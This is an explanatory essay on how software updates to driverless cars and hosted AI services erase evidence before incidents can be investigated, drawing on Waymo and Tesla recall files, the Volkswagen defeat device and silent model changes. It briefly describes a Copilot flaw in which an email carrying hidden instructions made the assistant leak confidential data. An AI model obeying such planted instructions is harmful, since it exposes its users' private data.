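# Software updates that change a system after an incident, before it can be investigated

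## What an investigator needs from a system that keeps changing

An over-the-air update is new software that a maker sends to a product through a network. Carmakers repair faults this way, and companies that host AI models change their services similarly, usually without the customer doing anything. Such updates let a maker remove a dangerous fault within days of learning about it, but they also mean that an investigator may examine a product whose software has changed since the accident.

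In an invented case, a driverless delivery van turns across a cycle lane on a Monday and breaks a cyclist's leg. The company's engineers decide that the van misjudges where bicycles are heading. They write a correction and install it on every van in the fleet by Friday, and the investigator arrives the following week.

She has to find out what the van did and why. If someone kept records, she can use them to establish how fast it was going, when it began to turn and whether its sensors had picked up the cyclist. Records often don't explain why it turned. A log may show that the software predicted that the cyclist would stop, without showing what in the scene led to that prediction. The natural way to find out is to replay the recorded scene through the same software, change one thing (the low sun, say, or a parked lorry) and see whether the van still turns. But the van now carries Friday's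 software, so if it waits for the cyclist, she learns something about the repair and little about why it turned on Monday. The engineers' explanation may well be right, but she has no way to check it.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, separate the same two questions, what happened and why, for AI systems in general, and add a third, which part of the system or its supply chain contributed. A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant built on a language model, shows that it is possible to know what happened without knowing why. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant give away confidential data, and Microsoft repaired the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the public notices describe what happened but omit the details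 that would explain why the assistant complied. To learn that, investigators would need logs of the email and the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning traces, and change logs covering the defences and the later patch. For incidents serious enough to justify a replay, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have the "same model version and runtime environment as in the incident".

### The parts of a deployed version

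An investigator who asks for the deployed version needs the exact software, model, settings and connected components that were running at a given moment. Makers change those parts separately, on different dates.

The main parts of a driverless-car system are the driving software, the map, the sensors and the staff who help remotely. On 21 May 2024 a car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. Nobody was hurt. Waymo then filed a recall, a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect, with the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (NHTSA, 2024) lists the driving software and the map as separate components with separate cut-off dates. It also gives four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision, including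 that the map lacked a hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface, and that the software had given the pole a low "damage score".

Waymo updated both the software and the map. Based on Waymo's description, an investigator who ran the old driving software with the new map would probably have seen the car avoid the pole, and might have concluded that the software was never at fault. Sensor changes raise the same problem, because a replaced or recalibrated camera gives unchanged software different images of the road.

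A deployed version can include people as well as software. In Austin on 12 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was loading children. It sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes this sequence. It is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, which was still working on the probable cause. An investigator could preserve all of the car's software and still have no access to the agent, the agent's training or what the agent saw on the screen.

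An AI service has more parts, most of them out of the customer's sight:

- the weights, which are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model responds
- the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that a developer gives the model before the user's input
- the surrounding code (often called scaffolding), which assembles the prompt and passes the model's output to other programs
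- filters that block or flag inputs and outputs
- tools and document stores that the model can consult, such as a browser or a company's files
- the serving hardware, along with the numerical precision at which the host runs the weights on it

A change to any of these can change what the user gets. Ezell and colleagues give the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after the company altered its system prompt in May 2025. Precision, the number of digits used to store each weight, is a less obvious example. A host can use fewer digits to save memory and time, but the rounding can alter the model's answers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that Together AI and Groq both hosted the openly published model gpt-oss-120b, but only Together AI stated the precision it used, so a customer could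 not tell whether the two were running the model in the same form.

Even the developer can have trouble telling which part of a system has changed. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in its coding tool, Claude Code, from high to medium because some users were facing extreme delays, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. A caching bug followed. On 16 April the company added a system prompt instruction meant to shorten answers. The instruction made the code worse, and the company withdrew it four days later. These problems were all in the products built around the models, so customers who called the models directly were unaffected. Anthropic says that each change affected a different share of traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and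 that its internal tests did not at first reproduce the problems. One reason, InfoQ (2026) reports, was that Anthropic's staff were using different builds from the public.

### How changes arrive

Makers often send an update to part of a fleet or user base at a time, so that a faulty version affects fewer people. Engineers call this a staged rollout. Because old and new versions run side by side, an investigator cannot tell from the date of an incident alone which version was involved. Waymo took seven weeks, from 7 November to 26 December 2024, to install one update across its cars, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). The last barrier collision that Waymo disclosed in the same filing happened on 11 December, so anyone investigating it would have had to find out which version that car was running that day.

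A hotfix is an urgent change made outside the normal release schedule, like the van company's Friday correction. A rollback returns a system to an earlier version. This usually removes evidence, because it replaces the version that caused the harm with the one before it.

Some changes are never announced, and an investigator who does not know that a system has changed will not think to ask for the earlier version. Abraham and Bucknall call a change "silent" when it materially affects what users see and the provider does not disclose it, whether the change is in the weights or in a filter. Such changes seem to happen. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), a monitoring study, checked 189 hosted model endpoints every hour for more than four months and reported 37 suspected changes.

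### Four kinds of loss

By the time the investigator reaches the van company, she may have lost any of four things, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

The version involved in an incident may have been replaced everywhere. After the pole crash, Waymo had new driving software on all 672 affected cars by 3 June and an updated map by 6 June, before it filed its report on 10 June. How much an investigator loses depends on whether the maker kept a copy of the old version, which it normally can.

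A system's settings can change while its version name stays the same, as happened with the reasoning effort in Claude Code. An assistant that consults a company's document store can also start giving different answers when employees add or delete files, even though nobody has updated the assistant. Investigators can restore the old settings in minutes if someone wrote them down, but otherwise they may never guess them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that organisations record the version identifier and configuration along with inputs and outputs, and keep a timestamped log of every later change, including those to safety filters and tool access.

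An investigator also needs records, which a copy of the software cannot restore. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank AI evidence by how quickly it decays. The chips' working memory comes first, since new data may overwrite it within a single request. Next is the full text that the model received, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents, which usually disappears with the request unless someone has logged it. Weights and training data last longest. Routine deletion can do as much damage to records as an update. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. They also report that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the provider stored nothing by default. Records that were complete a week after an incident might therefore be gone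 after two months.

Short retention protects users, so telling companies to keep more data would be too simple. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymized data.

Finally, access can end. AI companies retire models, after which customers can no longer use them, and the retirement date may differ between services. Abraham and Bucknall document that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed the model until 10 September, 143 days later. The developer may well keep the weights after that, but an outsider cannot run them without the developer's help. Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that, in general, the durable evidence, often the best for explaining a cause, usually sits with the provider, where the party first harmed is least able to reach it.

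### Repairing the fault and keeping the evidence

Even so, a maker that knows of a dangerous fault and has a working correction should be able to release it quickly without an outsider's permission. If the van company had left Monday's software running for another two weeks so that the investigator could examine it, its vans would have kept encountering cyclists with the fault uncorrected. The benefits of an investigation come later than those of a repair and are less certain.

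Keeping the old version can also prevent injuries. A correction written in a few days may fix the symptom and miss the cause, which is harder for anyone outside the company to detect without the old version. NHTSA is examining a possible case. On 9 November 2026 it opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles and their behaviour around school buses. Most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished installing the software remedy (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

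The conflict is worst when the only choices are to leave the fault running or to overwrite it, but there are often other options. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other AI systems with bodies, puts incident response in this order: stabilise the situation and protect people, preserve evidence, identify causes, correct the system, and validate the correction before returning the system to service. Because correction comes fourth, this order works only if people can be made safe before the system is corrected, which in practice means stopping the system or limiting what it does.

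In spring 2026 Waymo restricted where its cars could drive before it changed their software. On 18 May seven of its cars drove into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The next day the company restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the root causes. It began installing new software on 16 June and started to resume freeway trips on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The restriction reduced the risk during the four weeks before the update, which gave engineers time to look for causes.

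Having time for a repair did not guarantee that it would last. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles again restricted Waymo's freeway driving after further incursions into construction zones, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in all five operating areas where it had used them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*). Such pauses cost a taxi company money and inconvenience its riders. They would be much harder to justify for a system that a hospital relies on, where switching it off could hurt patients.

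A less demanding option is to copy the system before repairing it. The van company could have saved Monday's software, map, settings and logs before it sent out Friday's correction, and this would have added little to the days it spent writing that correction. So the strong case for repairing at once is rarely a reason not to make a copy first. Companies can even keep old versions usable. Abraham and Bucknall note that Replicate, a company that hosts AI models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents and lets customers keep using earlier ones.

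However, a copy will not include a remote assistant's judgement or another company's search engine as it stood on Monday. An outsider also has to trust that the copy is the version that was running when the harm occurred. For AI models, Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose replacing that trust with version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an observed behaviour to the exact version that produced it.

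## Recall files: faults repaired over the air while regulators were investigating

Carmakers in the United States must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) when they discover a safety defect, and the agency publishes much of the resulting paperwork. The documents are dated, so an outsider can often work out whether a company changed its software before NHTSA had finished investigating. Working out what the change did is harder. Most of the cases here involve Tesla, which sends its cars frequent over-the-air updates and has been through several long NHTSA investigations.

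### From complaint to recall query

NHTSA's defects office usually begins with a preliminary evaluation. Its staff review owners' complaints and crash reports and send the manufacturer an information request, a list of questions with a deadline. If the evidence looks serious enough, they upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, in which they test vehicles, examine more crashes and sometimes compare the product with its competitors. They can close the case at either stage.

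Manufacturers normally start recalls themselves, though NHTSA can order one if a company refuses. Once a company decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must file a defect report that describes the vehicles, the defect, the events that led to the decision and the remedy. The report is due within five working days of when the company knew, or should have known, of the defect. The company then repairs the vehicles free of charge, writes to their owners and tells NHTSA every quarter how many it has repaired. If there are signs that the remedy has failed, NHTSA can open a recall query.

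None of these steps requires a company to leave faulty software running, and the company can send out a remedy without waiting for NHTSA to approve it. After the Phoenix pole crash, for example, Waymo finished its repairs before it filed the recall. Some other countries have stricter rules on software updates.

US law generally doesn't require carmakers to report every software change. The duty to file depends on the defect, so a company can add a game to the dashboard without telling NHTSA, but it must file if it corrects a dangerous fault. Manufacturers must also send NHTSA copies of the defect notices they send to dealers and owners, even when the defect doesn't affect safety. Otherwise, NHTSA mostly learns about updates by asking manufacturers.

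In *Information Request ID PE24033-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla about a remote-parking feature, NHTSA asked which software version each crashed car had been running. It also asked for a log of every relevant change, with the reason for it, the version numbers before and after, and the reduction in crashes that Tesla had expected and then observed. Tesla also had to list changes it might release in the next 120 days. A company that doesn't answer fully risks penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. But none of the ten numbered questions expressly asks Tesla to provide a working copy of the old software, or to hold back a change until NHTSA has looked at it.

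The federal record-keeping rules have a similar gap. Manufacturers must keep complaints, warranty records, internal analyses and other material about malfunctions that may affect safety, and must keep them for years. But the rules don't expressly require manufacturers to keep a replaced software release in a form that can still be run.

### The emergency-light update of 2021

On 13 August 2021 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, in response to eleven crashes in which Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes, such as parked police cars and fire engines. Autopilot combines a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to supervise both.

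In late September, while that investigation was under way, Tesla updated some of its cars without filing a recall. The update was meant to detect flashing emergency lights in the dark. When a car on Autopilot detected them, it would alert the driver and change its speed.

NHTSA (2021) objected in a letter of 12 October. It wrote that a manufacturer must file a recall notice if it sends out an over-the-air update to mitigate a defect that poses "an unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety." The agency asked whether Tesla intended to file one and, if not, what its technical or legal basis was for declining. Tesla had until 1 November to answer, and the maximum penalty for a related series of violations was about $115 million.

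In the letter, NHTSA also asked Tesla to assess, for each crash on its list, whether the timing or outcome would have changed if the car had already had the update. An investigator with both versions of the software and the recorded data could try to find out, but NHTSA was asking the manufacturer to do it and would have had little means of checking the answer.

Tesla said little in public about the dispute. It had disbanded its media relations department, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety Regulator Questions Tesla on No Recall With Autopilot Update* (2021). Carrier Management (2021) reported that Tesla partially answered an earlier set of questions, from August, and asked NHTSA to treat the whole response as confidential. Sympathetic outsiders made the case for Tesla. CleanTechnica's *The NHTSA Wants Tesla To Declare A Recall For An Industry-Leading Software* (2021) called the demand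 petty, arguing that Tesla had added a safety feature beyond what anyone expects of a car, rather than fixed a substandard car.

I think this argument deserves some weight.

If regulators treated every safety improvement as an admission of a defect, companies would have a reason to hold improvements back. But NHTSA's letter covered only updates that mitigate an unreasonable risk, and Tesla released this one about six weeks after the agency began investigating crashes of the same kind. The timing doesn't prove that the investigation prompted the update, which Tesla may have been developing for much longer.

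NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in June 2022. *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (NHTSA, 2022) mentions the agency's October request but gives no ruling on whether the update had needed a recall. By then the agency had turned its attention to the drivers. It had analysed sixteen crashes, and where there was video, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the first impact. Most of the drivers had apparently satisfied the car's checks on their attention, and in the eleven crashes with enough data, none took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Better detection of flashing lights might have prevented some of these crashes, but it would not have explained why inattentive drivers could keep using a system that required their attention.

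The same file has a small example of the information lost when software changes during an investigation. NHTSA added crashes in Petaluma in September 2021 and Desert Center in January 2022. Its public list gives the month and place but not the software version, so a reader can't tell whether either car had the new light detection.

### A steering fault and a late recall

Tesla filed a recall for a power-steering fault long after it had started repairing the cars. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 July 2023, after 12 owners of 2023 Model 3 and Model Y cars reported losing steering control. Tesla answered an information request in September. On 19 October it began sending out a software release that, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of EPAS Steering*, resolves a loss of power-steering assistance when the car reaches 0 mph.

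NHTSA continued its investigation. By February 2024 it had identified 2,388 complaints and one crash, and it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, according to its *Loss of steering control* (2024). Green Car Reports found that Tesla did not file its US recall until February 2025, about sixteen months after the first cars received the repair. Tesla had spent over a year on technical reviews with an unnamed regulator outside the United States. It maintained in its *Revised Chronology of the Defect Determination for SB-25-00-004* that the recall was voluntary and "not in response to" NHTSA's investigation.

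Tesla attributed the fault to overstressed circuits on a printed circuit board, and said its design prevented a loss of assistance while the car was moving. But most of the owners' complaints that gave a speed put it between 5 and 35 mph, and about one in ten put it at 35 mph or more. These accounts may be compatible, since a driver could lose assistance at a stop sign and notice only after pulling away. To check, an investigator would want to compare cars on the old release with cars on the new one, but the number still on the old release was presumably shrinking from October 2023.

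With the owner's permission, NHTSA had recovered the steering rack from the crashed car, so it had some evidence that no update could overwrite. Quartz (2026) reported that the agency closed the investigation after the recall, which covered roughly 376,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) gives the closing date as 25 June 2026.

### The Autopilot recall

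The Autopilot investigation ended in a much larger recall, and in a new investigation of the remedy. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes reported up to 30 August 2023. The agency set aside 489 of them, because the data was insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

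- 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to
- 145 in which the car left the road in slippery conditions
- 111 in which it left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident

Fourteen people died in these crashes. According to *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal collisions. In 59 of those, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers' attention on the road, given how much of the driving it took over.

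NHTSA depended heavily on Tesla for this evidence. For the 510 more recent crashes, it relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some. Tesla did not know about every crash, because its cars mostly sent data after impacts that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18 percent of police-reported crashes in the United States set off an airbag. NHTSA found the pattern across all of Tesla's hardware versions but did not publish a breakdown by software release.

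NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in meetings from October to December 2023. Tesla filed recall 23V838 on 12 December, covering 2,031,220 vehicles. It wrote that it did not agree with the agency's analysis and was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Tesla has repeatedly said Autopilot is for a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel. On the recall form, Tesla listed the component involved as every version of Autosteer up to the one containing the remedy. The recalled cars dated back to 2012, so the form does not show whether some releases were worse than others.

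The remedy made five changes. It enlarged and moved the attention warnings on some models, checked drivers more closely just after they engaged Autopilot, applied stricter checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways, and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. It also let drivers engage Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With that setting on, accidentally nudging the wheel switched off the cruise control as well as the automatic steering, so the car slowed noticeably. Previously, the cruise control could stay on, and the car would keep going with nobody steering.

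### Did the remedy work?

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query, RQ24009. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons for the query: crashes in cars that already had the remedy, poor results in the agency's preliminary tests, and further updates that Tesla had not included in the recall.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter sent to Tesla in May, reports 20 crashes in repaired cars. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved slippery roads and five followed an accidental steering override. The single-pull setting should have helped with the last group, but it was off by default in cars that received the remedy as an update. Owners had to turn it on in a menu and could turn it off again, even while driving. NHTSA did not publish whether any of the five drivers had turned it on.

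At its test centre, the agency covered the cabin camera that monitors the driver and compared cars with and without the remedy. It found no difference in when the warnings began. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said in *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes* (Krisher, 2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as it could get away with.

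The 20 crashes are weaker evidence than the test. Tesla had promised better warnings, which would be expected to prevent only some crashes, so 20 crashes in a fleet of two million cars could mean that the remedy had done nothing or that it had worked fairly well. To find out which, NHTSA needed to know how far people had driven on Autopilot with and without the remedy. It asked Tesla for those distances week by week, and for the date each car had received and installed the update.

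Cars received the remedy at different times, so for a while updated cars could be compared with cars still on older software. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had repaired 1,821,966 cars by its first quarterly report, which left about 209,000 on older software. By January 2026 fewer than 24,000 remained. The comparison would still have had problems, since people who put off installing an update may drive differently from people who don't.

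Tesla had also changed the remedy after releasing it, adjusting how sensitive the new attention checks were and the period over which they sampled the driver's behaviour. So "the remedy" could mean different software in January and in April, and an investigator who counted crashes before and after the recall would be treating several versions as one.

Tesla had also released two updates outside the recall, one to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning, when tyres lose their grip on a wet road, and another to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes. NHTSA had raised both conditions with Tesla before the recall. It now asked why the recall had not included the updates, how many crashes Tesla had expected each to prevent, and how many each had prevented. This repeated the 2021 dispute, except that NHTSA was asking about particular crash types it had already documented. The updates also complicated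 NHTSA's own work, because any fall in slippery-road crashes in the spring of 2024 could have been due to the recall, the hydroplaning update or drier weather.

Tesla's answers are not public. The first arrived on 1 July 2024, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that the company requested confidentiality for all of it. In late August, NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla until 4 September to send its attachments on the updates outside the recall. The agency does not appear to have published a finding since then, and the query still seems to be open more than two and a half years after it began.

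### Smart Summon: six updates and no recall

NHTSA's investigation of Actually Smart Summon, a feature that lets a Tesla owner use a phone to summon the car across a car park, ended without a recall. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation covering about 2.6 million vehicles on 6 January 2025. Tesla released two updates on 15 January, a day before the date on NHTSA's information request, and two more by the end of the month. It released a fifth on 6 February and a sixth on 20 November. NHTSA closed the case on 3 April 2026.

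NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) reports 159 incidents, of which 97 were crashes. Nobody was hurt, and almost all the reported crashes caused minor property damage. Of millions of sessions, well under 1 percent led to an incident. NHTSA cited the incidents' low frequency and low severity as its reasons for closing the investigation, but added that the closure "does not constitute a finding that a safety-related defect does not exist".

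Some of the coverage suggested a broader finding than the one in NHTSA's closing summary. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* reported that the agency had determined the updates adequately addressed the problems. The summary describes each update's purpose and states that some of them improved the car's performance, but it gives no count of incidents before and after each update and mentions no test of the updated cars.

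The updates don't match the incidents very well either. Four of the six dealt with blocked cameras, and NHTSA had tied camera blockage to two crashes, both in snowy car parks. The fifth concerned moving gates, after a car hit a gate arm at a garage exit. But the incidents mostly involved parking gates, cars parked alongside and short bollards, often early in a session when the person holding the phone couldn't see all the way round the car. The November update, which added object detections from a second neural network, may have helped with these. NHTSA said at the start that it also planned to examine the feature's top speed and delays in the phone connection, but the closing summary gives no results on either.

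Closing the case was still defensible. An agency with limited staff has good reason to focus on crashes that kill people, and Tesla had quickly corrected the faults that could be identified. In the same period NHTSA upgraded its investigation of how Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility, about which it had more serious concerns. It also closed a 2022 investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing the low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

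Tesla did not file a recall for the Summon updates, so nobody outside the company knows how well they worked. A recall would have required Tesla to describe a defect and report quarterly on how many cars it had repaired. If the crashes had continued, NHTSA could have opened a recall query. Without a recall, the agency would have to start again with a new investigation.

### Volkswagen: regulators test the update

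Regulators can learn a lot by testing an update themselves. The best-known case is Volkswagen's diesel recall, although that update was installed in workshops, not over the air. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published measurements showing that two Volkswagen diesels emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the rules allowed. The company blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014, while regulators were still asking questions, it began a voluntary recall to install new software.

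According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of 18 September 2015, the California Air Resources Board, the state's emissions regulator, tested cars with the recall software in the laboratory and on the road, and found that the recall had brought only a limited benefit. In a letter to Volkswagen the same day, the board explained how it had narrowed the problem down. An official emissions test is a fixed routine on rollers, so the board's engineers devised a different test that repeated one part of the standard routine. The updated car used more exhaust-cleaning fluid at the start, but then too little, and emissions rose as the test went on.

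None of Volkswagen's explanations accounted for the cars' high emissions outside official tests, and the regulators would not approve its 2016 diesels until it gave one that did. In September 2015 the company admitted that the cars contained a defeat device, software that detected official tests and fully controlled emissions only during them.

According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted in its 2017 plea agreement with the US Justice Department, employees told regulators that a software update from around 2014 would improve the cars. They knew that the update also refined the deception by using the angle of the steering wheel to recognise tests more reliably, since nobody turns the wheel when a car is tested on rollers.

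The regulators' method in the Volkswagen case would also work for honest mistakes. Volkswagen was committing fraud, and the Tesla files above contain no similar allegation. The regulators had measurements from before the update, could obtain updated cars, and chose test conditions that the company had not planned for. Emissions are easier to test than driving because a car produces them continuously, whereas a driving fault may show up once in many thousands of miles. NHTSA's test of the Autopilot warnings came closest to this approach and produced the clearest evidence in that recall query.

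### Crash reports without a version

Researchers outside government can rarely run such tests across a whole fleet, but they could in principle look for patterns in crash data. Under its Standing General Order, NHTSA has required companies since 2021 to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance and automated driving systems. Each report has a field for the system version in use at the time, and in 2023 the agency added separate fields for hardware and software versions. With this version data and the mileage driven on each release, anyone could check whether a type of crash became rarer after an update.

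Companies can keep the version out of the public data. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, they may claim confidentiality for the version, whether the car was operating in the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA still receives all three. A redaction shows only that the company has claimed confidentiality, not that the agency has ruled on the claim, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025).

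Tesla makes this claim for the software version on virtually all of its reports, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, last updated in October 2026. This affects most of the data, because Tesla accounts for roughly 85 percent of the reports on driver-assistance systems, nearly 4,000 crashes. Tesla also withholds 99.9 percent of its written accounts. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold essentially none of theirs, but Electrek's comparison doesn't cover how often those four companies withhold the software version.

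Tesla's stated reason is that it would "suffer financial harm" if the information became public. This is plausible, because crash counts by version would show competitors and buyers which releases had done badly, and they might unfairly blame a release that had more crashes only because it had been on more cars for longer. However, an outside investigator needs the same information to find out whether a repair worked. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection as trade secrets, but argues that companies should rarely be allowed to keep the details of a crash on a public road confidential.

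Electrek's reporters have tried to get round the redactions by matching reports to local news stories by town, month, vehicle and time of crash. They have identified several fatal crashes that the press had covered without mentioning driver assistance. This method can show who died and where, but not which software release the car was running.

Even NHTSA can receive the version too late for it to be of much use. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry into Tesla crash reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Most had been due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla attributed the delay to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Other companies may themselves learn of a crash late. Consumer Reports cites a federal investigation which found that Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks afterwards, from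 a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when investigators contacted the company.

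## Waymo and school buses: one fault followed through successive software versions

In the autumn of 2025, bus cameras and bystanders repeatedly filmed Waymo's driverless cars passing school buses that had stopped for children. Drivers in the US generally have to wait until a stopped school bus turns off its flashing red lights and folds in its stop sign. Waymo owns all the affected cars, and it told NHTSA which software release introduced the fault and which removed it. Outsiders can therefore trace this fault across versions more closely than any of the Tesla faults.

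Most of the dates below come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The rest come from NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened preliminary evaluation PE25013, and *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which lists NHTSA's questions for Waymo.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Software on the driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the release that introduced the fault | Mostly older releases |
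| Mid-September | Waymo installs that release across most of the fleet | Mostly faulty |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later linked to the fault | Mostly faulty |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens PE25013 | Faulty |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on a hotfix | Faulty |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix in stages | Faulty on some cars, corrected on others |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to hold a recall | Corrected |
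| 3 December | NHTSA asks which version each car had been running | Corrected |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles | Corrected |

### Waymo's explanation

Waymo programs its cars to keep out of the way of what it calls priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. Earlier releases had this feature too, but Waymo reported that the feature caused this behaviour only after the August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software would sometimes calculate that a car stopped or stopping for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

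Waymo said the corrected software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. It did not say whether it also changed the predictions back. If it didn't, the cars could still have been relying on bad predictions in other situations. An investigator could check by running the August release and the one before it on the same recorded scenes, but would need working copies of both.

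Waymo's account also helps answer a question Koopman raises in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, which is whether the cars had been passing school buses all along or whether this was new. If it was new, he argues, Waymo had built its safety record on different software, and that record had failed to predict how the cars would behave around school buses. NHTSA put the record at 100 million miles by July 2025, the month before the faulty release.

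There is some evidence of an older problem. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine Waymo violations since May 2025, and a release dated August cannot have caused a violation in May. This doesn't contradict Waymo, whose claim covers only one behaviour, because a car could have passed a bus in May for some other reason.

### Two versions on the road at once

In the first event on Waymo's list, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then carried on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Waymo found the event by monitoring its fleet. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo came out of a side street, drove around the front of a stopped bus near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened its investigation after seeing a media report about the Atlanta car. These could be the same event, but the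 descriptions don't quite match, since NHTSA wrote that the Atlanta car had first stopped. The agency added that there had probably been other events like it, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that their cars were passing stopped school buses more often. They wrote a correction, which took 13 days to install across the fleet.

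On 5 November, Waymo wrote to Austin's school district to say that software updates were in place, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers. The district then recorded five more violations in quick succession, compared with an average of about 1.5 a week over the whole term. In one, a car drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. The lawyers concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

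They may have been right about the speed, but the five violations are poor evidence about whether the correction worked. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last violation in the district's count to 14 November, three days before Waymo finished the rollout, so each of the five cars could have been running either version. If all five were running the new software, the correction was failing within days of its release, but if all five were running the old software, the violations are not evidence about the correction at all. Waymo's recall report does not give the number of cars updated each day, or whether Austin's cars were updated early or late.

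Waymo could settle the matter from its own records, since it used information about each vehicle's software to determine which cars the recall covered. It also attributed a traffic citation from 14 November to the recalled fault, which implies that at least one car had not yet received the hotfix that day.

The hotfix release also contained other improvements to how the cars behave around stopped school buses. If cars on the new release passed fewer stopped buses, an investigator could not be sure that the correction was responsible, even with complete version records.

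### Twelve citations and nineteen violations

Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations dated from 25 September to 14 November. Austin ISD counted 19 violations between the start of the school year in August and its letter of 20 November. Waymo's total therefore omits at least seven of Austin's violations, and more if any of the 12 citations came from another city.

Waymo counted only citations that it had traced to this behaviour, while the district counted every illegal pass, whatever the cause. Some of the seven may have happened before 25 September, and some may not have led to a citation by the time Waymo filed.

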